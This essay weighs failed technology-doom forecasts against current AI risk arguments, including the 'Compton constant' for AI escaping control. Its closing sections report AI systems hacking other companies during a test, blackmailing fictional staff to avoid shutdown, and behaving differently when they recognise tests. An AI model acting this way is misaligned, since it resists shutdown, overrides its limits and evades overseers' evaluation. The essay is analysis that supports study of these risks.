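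The precautions may have prevented an epidemic, but there are good reasons to think most of the experiments were never very dangerous. Researchers tested one of the fears directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found the result far less infectious than the virus. From the late 1970s the US government gradually relaxed its rules. Thousands of laboratories have since done such experiments with few special precautions, and there has been no epidemic. Those later years are much better evidence than the first few, when everyone was careful. They are weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, such as those on deadly viruses, because strict rules for them remain.

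Berg's group said that some of the new molecules might prove hazardous and asked for time to find out. It gave no probability, so its warning cannot be scored as an overstatement.

### Ten warnings of extinction

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record that it was correct. Imagine a thousand planets where each such warning has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and another thousand where the chance is 20 per cent. Each planet receives ten independent warnings, and everyone on it dies if any of them is true. The survivors in both groups would have the same record of ten false warnings.

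The chance of surviving all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, on a safer planet and 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 per cent, on a more dangerous one. About 904 safer planets and 107 dangerous ones will still have people. Historians on all 1,011 will find that every warning of extinction has been false. Because their records are identical, they cannot use them to work out the true rate.

Survivors may still learn something from being alive. If a survivor first thought the two kinds of planet equally likely, she can reason that hers has an 89 per cent chance of being the safer kind, because 904 of the 1,011 surviving planets are. The next warning then has about a 3 per cent chance of being true.

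Some philosophers reject this step, arguing that she should learn nothing from her survival because she could not have observed her own extinction. On this view, she should stay at 50 per cent, and the next warning has a 10.5 per cent chance of being true. John Leslie's story of a firing squad is a strong reply. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

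Leslie's argument is persuasive, but on the 107 dangerous planets that survive, the same reasoning leads everyone to believe that they are probably safe, and nobody is left on the planets whose history would have corrected them. Survivors therefore need other evidence, such as near misses, smaller accidents, or measurements of the process that might kill them.

The difficulty disappears when a disaster leaves survivors, because the true warnings then stay in the record:

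| True warnings out of ten | Chance if 1% are true | Chance if 20% are true | Chance that the planet is of the safer kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 10.7% | 89% |
| One | 9.1% | 26.8% | 25% |
| Two | 0.4% | 30.2% | 1% |
| Three or more | 0.01% | 32.2% | Less than 0.1% |

If people can survive the disasters, 89 per cent of the dangerous planets will have had at least one by the tenth warning, and their historians will know that such warnings can come true. If the disasters kill everyone, only the record in the first row will ever have people left to read it.

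Most of the forecasts that people cite as failures predicted events that humanity would have survived. There would still have been historians after a devastating air war in Europe, in a world with 20 nuclear powers and probably after most nuclear wars, so a lack of survivors cannot explain the absence of those disasters from the historical record.

### Blaming the method

Ben Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium in 2026, argues that so many failed warnings should make people suspicious of how writers produce them. Between the wars, most writers feared that ever more destructive weapons would end civilisation, but didn't name a particular weapon. Later they feared fallout from bombs laced with cobalt, then famine in the 1970s, which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968), then the exhaustion of metals and fuels. In each case, according to Landau-Taylor, writers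 showed that a disaster was possible in principle and then assumed, without a good argument, that it would happen soon, and the public lost interest after twenty or thirty years.

He chose famous warnings that failed, so his cases cannot show how often warnings are false. Some of them did not come true because people acted on them. He points out that industry has replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and that rich countries have cleaned up their rivers and largely ended acid rain, but governments ordered much of this after scientists warned them. Hansen and Tickner count both acid rain and ozone loss among the real risks.

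Even so, repeated failures are evidence against the method that produced them. Suppose ten warnings about separate, survivable dangers all assumed that because a disaster was possible, it would happen soon, and all ten failed without anyone having prevented the disaster. Someone who initially thought the method equally likely to be right 20 per cent of the time or 1 per cent of the time should, by the arithmetic in the table, lower the probability of the 20 per cent rate from 50 to 11 per cent. If the ten warnings were one prediction repeated by ten people, they count as a single failure, and the probability falls only to 45 per cent.

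A failed forecast should reduce trust only in warnings that use the same method. Ehrlich's mistake about famine is a reason to doubt other writers who turn a trend into a date for the collapse of society. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer had identified a reaction that others could test, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, so Ehrlich's mistake is hardly a reason to doubt them.

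## How the atomic and nanotechnology cases are used in arguments about AI

People who fear that AI could kill everyone often cite Rutherford, who called hopes of atomic power "moonshine" nine years before the Chicago reactor ran. Skeptics cite the predicted nanotechnology war, which never happened. Both sides are usually arguing about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

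### Experts who said no

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive, and about two-thirds said it would take more than 25 years. Etzioni called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. They also pointed out that Szilard thought of the chain reaction within a day of Rutherford's speech.

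Some writers use the atomic case to argue about AI. They say that the world's leading expert dismissed a dangerous technology and that other scientists built it within a few years. They conclude that it is unwise to rely on experts who doubt that superintelligence will come.

Yudkowsky had used the same history in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), and Ord used it in *The Precipice* (2020). Both also cited Fermi's "remote possibility" and Wilbur Wright's 1908 recollection that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Ord concluded that denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it".

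Michael Aird agreed with that conclusion but thought the cases supported it less well than Ord and Yudkowsky implied. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, he pointed out that Fermi meant a ten per cent chance, which may have been a good estimate. Wright told his story after he had become famous for flying, and he may have embellished it. His original remark may also have been a complaint after a bad day in 1901, and he never published it as a forecast.

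Yudkowsky had also argued that most people learned about atomic bombs from the headlines about Hiroshima, and that the world might get as little warning of human-level AI. Aird replied that a secret wartime military project is a poor guide to AI, because private companies lead the field and have worked far more openly.

His best objection was that someone looking for experts' mistakes could find four good examples whether experts were right 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent. Finding four is therefore almost no evidence of how often experts are right.

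In the comments, one reader replied to Aird that it hardly matters whether Fermi estimated badly or expressed himself badly, because AI researchers who privately think the chance is ten per cent but call it "remote" in public will mislead their listeners. Aird accepted much of this, but added that a listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did. Another reader doubted that these four cases were any more ambiguous than the average twentieth-century prediction, and thought a critic could always find a reason to excuse a bad prediction.

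Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defended the use of hand-picked cases. He argued that if there have been only a hundred really important technologies, and two of them, flight and nuclear weapons, took almost the whole world by surprise, then the next one has at least a 2 per cent chance of doing the same, whatever happened with the other 98.

Kokotajlo's argument is enough to support Ord's conclusion, since a 2 per cent chance matters when a mistake could kill everyone. But his list of a hundred technologies includes only ones that somebody built, and leaves out machines that experts dismissed and nobody ever made work. We can therefore use it to estimate how likely a technology is to surprise people if it arrives, but not whether it will arrive.

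The argument also applies to fewer experts than it did in 2016. In July 2026 Democracy Now! reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI firms had asked the US government to back international efforts to slow the most advanced work to a deliberate pace. If poor forecasting is a reason to discount experts' doubts about new technology, it is also a reason to discount their fears. Szilard was right about the chain reaction in 1933, but in 1950 he popularised the idea that bombs laced with cobalt could make the whole earth radioactive. According to Palladium, that idea was poorly founded because the weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe.

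### Yudkowsky's record

People usually cite the nanotechnology case to argue that Yudkowsky's confidence that AI will kill everyone deserves no special weight. They point out that in 1999 he was confident that nanotechnology would soon do so, and he was wrong.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this case in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die and could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, at a few per cent, which he called extremely high. He argued only that people should trust Yudkowsky's estimate no more than that of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

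According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky helped found a research institute in large part because he planned to head off nanotechnology with a superintelligence. In 2001 he expected the institute's small team to build the superintelligence by about 2008 or 2010. In 2008, debating the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers making the breakthrough in a basement with modest computers. AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data.

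Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had written down the first cases that came to mind. He had wanted to show that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised that he could not defend a claim that broad.

Picking out a failed forecast biases the evidence more when the critic had more forecasts to choose from. Suppose that 95 per cent of the forecasts a person makes with 95 per cent confidence come true. A critic who searches twenty of her independent forecasts has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, so finding one would not show that she was overconfident. If he looks only at the three beliefs on which she based her career, the chance falls to 14 per cent. The nanotechnology forecast is comparable to those three beliefs because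 Yudkowsky built an organisation on it, so its failure is evidence that he was overconfident.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was only about twenty, and that a critic could embarrass anyone by quoting their school essays. In his later reflections on the post, Garfinkel rejects the comparison because very few people of twenty decide for themselves that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and then spend years trying to prevent it. He also thinks the early forecast is much more like Yudkowsky's present one than a typical school essay would be.

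Yudkowsky has also disavowed his early work, telling readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That would be a good answer if he had explained what went wrong with his forecasting, but Garfinkel could find only explanations of why he had been slow to see that AI was dangerous. In a later dialogue, Yudkowsky said it was unfair to expect a probability distribution from him in 1999 because almost nobody attached them to forecasts then. But in *The Plan to Singularity*, written that year, he gave a 95 per cent range for the arrival of nanotechnology.

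The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different defence in the comments. He argued that cautious people have clean track records because they rarely claim anything new, while anyone who opens up a subject will have a mixed one. He thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that he was writing about Yudkowsky's probabilities, and that an original thinker can still give unreliable ones.

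Each of them is right about a different decision. Someone choosing which ideas to study can follow Ngo, because a good idea is worth studying whether the probability is 45 per cent or 90. Someone dividing money between dangers needs to know the probability. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of disaster from AI at 99.99 per cent. At that probability, preventing a deadly pandemic would save humanity in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would destroy it in all the others. At 50 per cent, it would save humanity in one future out of two, making the same work worth 5,000 times as much.

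Even if Garfinkel is right, his argument applies to only one forecaster. Many other people worry about AI for their own reasons, as he says, and most of them never predicted a war with nanotechnology.

### Doom forecasts that keep failing

In an April 2026 essay in Palladium, Landau-Taylor applies the same reasoning to the public as a whole. Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War the public has repeatedly believed that technology was about to destroy civilisation, and has been wrong every time. The essay concludes that because the fear of AI has spread in the same way, people should suspect that it is wrong too.

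He says such a fear spreads after intellectuals explain how a disaster could happen soon. The careful ones admit which of their assumptions are weak, but activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without those admissions. He gives *AI 2027* as an example. Many readers took its title as a prediction, and it later needed a note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely single year and that its authors' middle estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

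According to Landau-Taylor, people have imagined hostile machines at least since the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and today's campaigners have added the claim that such machines are coming soon. He thinks this claim rests on little more than a shared feeling, which their models and surveys conceal. He also notes that Yudkowsky now refuses to give dates. This protects Yudkowsky from another failure like his 1999 forecast, but it makes his current forecast much harder to test.

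How a belief spreads is poor evidence of whether it is true. If AI were about to kill everyone, intellectuals would still write about it first, and journalists would still leave out the caveats. Landau-Taylor accepts that readers must judge each forecast on its technical merits, and that technology's destructive power has kept growing. His essay is most useful as advice to look for a gap between "this could happen" and "this will happen soon".

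He adds that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found the companies that now lead the field. If so, the warnings hastened the development of the technology they were about.

### A reactor and a bomb

Some writers use nuclear history to argue that AI could become dangerous suddenly. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace shows that this analogy draws on two separate events, which support different claims.

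In one analogy, Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a pile of uranium becoming critical. Adding uranium does little until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction grows much faster than anyone could have assembled the pile. Similarly, researchers might improve an AI for years with little effect until it became good enough to improve itself. The analogy could support the claim that a single AI might go from weak to overwhelming before people could respond.

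As in Szilard's chain reaction, the claim depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement lets the AI find. If *k* is 0.9, each improvement that people make leads to ten in total, including itself, and progress stops when people stop. If *k* is 1 or more, progress continues without them until something else runs short, such as computer chips or electricity. The time each round takes also matters. The reaction in the Chicago pile grew slowly enough for Fermi's team to shut it down. By counting neutrons as they stacked the pile, they had also worked out beforehand which layer would make it critical. Nobody has measured *k* for AI nearly as well.

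The other event is the leap in explosive power between 1940 and 1945. It could support the claim that a new kind of AI might be thousands of times better than the one before it, with nothing in between. Grace doubts this claim has any basis, because she sees nothing in AI like the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

She also denies that critical mass caused the leap. Physicists did not know that they needed concentrated uranium until after the discovery of fission in 1938. Even if bombs had then grown stronger gradually until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Someone who remembers only that AI is like nuclear weapons, and that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, may conclude that AI will too, although neither event supports that conclusion.

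### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed a "Compton constant" for AI, the probability that a superintelligence will escape human control. They named it after Arthur Compton and the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the air. They argue that the atomic bomb's physicists calculated the risk before they took it, and that AI companies, which are taking a comparable risk, should do the same. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's calculations put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 per cent. He says it is not enough for companies to "feel good about it", and wants several of them to agree on a method for calculating the risk.

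The figure behind the name "Compton constant" is very uncertain, and published versions differ by up to a factor of ninety. Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, reported three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which proposes the constant, gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a *Guardian* article copied on News Sniffer, gives one in three million.

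Bethe insisted that Buck had misunderstood Compton. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives Buck's account more credence, because Compton apparently never tried to correct it, and concludes that Compton probably did make the statement. Even so, the secret report on igniting the atmosphere only compared energy gained with energy lost, which other physicists could check, and gave no probability.

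Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI escapes control. Tegmark's group treats supervision as a contest between an AI and the systems that oversee it, and hopes to estimate the constant from contests in realistic settings. The estimate will depend heavily on how closely those contests resemble a real escape attempt. Even for a particle collider, whose physics is far better understood, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* quotes upper limits on the risk that range from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on how cautious the assumptions are. A company that could choose its own assumptions could therefore get almost any value for the constant.

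The group also notes that humanity will run the risk more than once. If each new generation of AI had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance of keeping control through seventy generations would be about even. A small constant is therefore not very reassuring unless the company also says how often it will take the risk.

The proposal is useful even if the calculation doesn't produce a reliable number. A company required to publish its calculation would have to state its assumptions, and outsiders could then challenge them, as Breit's group was able to recheck the theory of atmospheric ignition.

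### Bill Joy's warning, applied to AI

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which quotes at length from the article in which Bill Joy warned about nanotechnology and genetic engineering and takes a section title from it, "A surprising and terrible empowerment". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

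Amodei reasons that mass murder requires both motive and ability. People who could make and release a plague are usually highly trained and have careers to lose, so they seldom want to. An AI that could guide anyone through the work would give that ability to people who do want to. Suppose one person in a million would kill on that scale if they could. Among 10,000 trained specialists there are probably none, but among a billion AI users there would be about a thousand. Even if AI gave the ability to only one in a thousand of those people, one of them would have it.

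Joy's record is a reason for caution, because he gave much the same warning about nanotechnology and robotics, and a quarter of a century later neither has enabled an individual to kill millions. But Amodei uses Joy's reasoning about individuals without adopting his dates, and applies it mainly to biology, where the dangerous organisms already exist. His argument assumes that advice from an AI can replace years of laboratory practice, which is doubtful. Researchers can test that assumption by giving beginners an AI and a harmless organism to work with, whereas nobody could have tested Joy's fears about assemblers.

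### Where AI differs from both cases

| | Atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945 | Molecular assemblers | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Not until July 1945 | No | Yes, though not superintelligence |
| What can people measure? | How readily nuclei split | Whether a tool can place a few atoms | Which tasks it completes and how it behaves in tests |
| Who pays for the work? | Governments at war | Hardly anyone | Mainly companies that sell the product |
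| What is still a forecast? | Before Trinity, the yield | Nearly everything | Whether it will escape control, and what it would do |

Commercial incentives matter to the comparison because Drexler expected useful products to lead to assemblers, and they did not. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* cites a 2002 forecast that nanotechnology would be a trillion-dollar market by 2015. Companies profited from better screens and vaccines, which did not require assemblers. In AI, according to the essay, the famous demonstration and the product are the same thing. A company that makes its chatbot better at planning and acting on its own is directly improving the abilities that people fear.

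Those abilities are growing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI can complete half the time. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that this figure rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours by April 2026, although METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. That is about fifteen doublings in seven years, or one every six months, and Globaia gives the current rate as one every 129 days. No similar graph of progress towards assemblers existed in 1999.

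A steady rise does not look like the leap in explosive power that came with the atomic bomb, but it doesn't rule out a threshold like the Chicago pile's. The number of neutrons in a pile also rises smoothly before the pile becomes critical.

Evidence also comes from how AI systems have behaved. According to Democracy Now!, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an experimental system had hacked into other companies during what was meant to be a controlled test. Amodei describes laboratory experiments in which his company's model, Claude, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and says that models from the other major developers often did the same. Critics call such experiments artificial, but Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

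But an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem the physicists did not have when measuring uranium. Amodei reports that one version of Claude could recognise some of its tests, and that a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it treated a test as real. Good test results before release are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

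None of this settles whether AI will cause human extinction. METR's figure covers only software tasks, and a system that can do two days' programming might never try to harm anyone, or might try and fail. The July incident is evidence that an AI can break out of a test and attack computers its makers never meant it to touch, but overpowering humanity would be far harder. In 2022 Garfinkel and Yudkowsky could examine the same AI systems, yet Garfinkel put the danger at a few per cent and Yudkowsky at almost 100 per cent. They disagreed mainly about what much more capable systems would do, and nobody had such a system to test.
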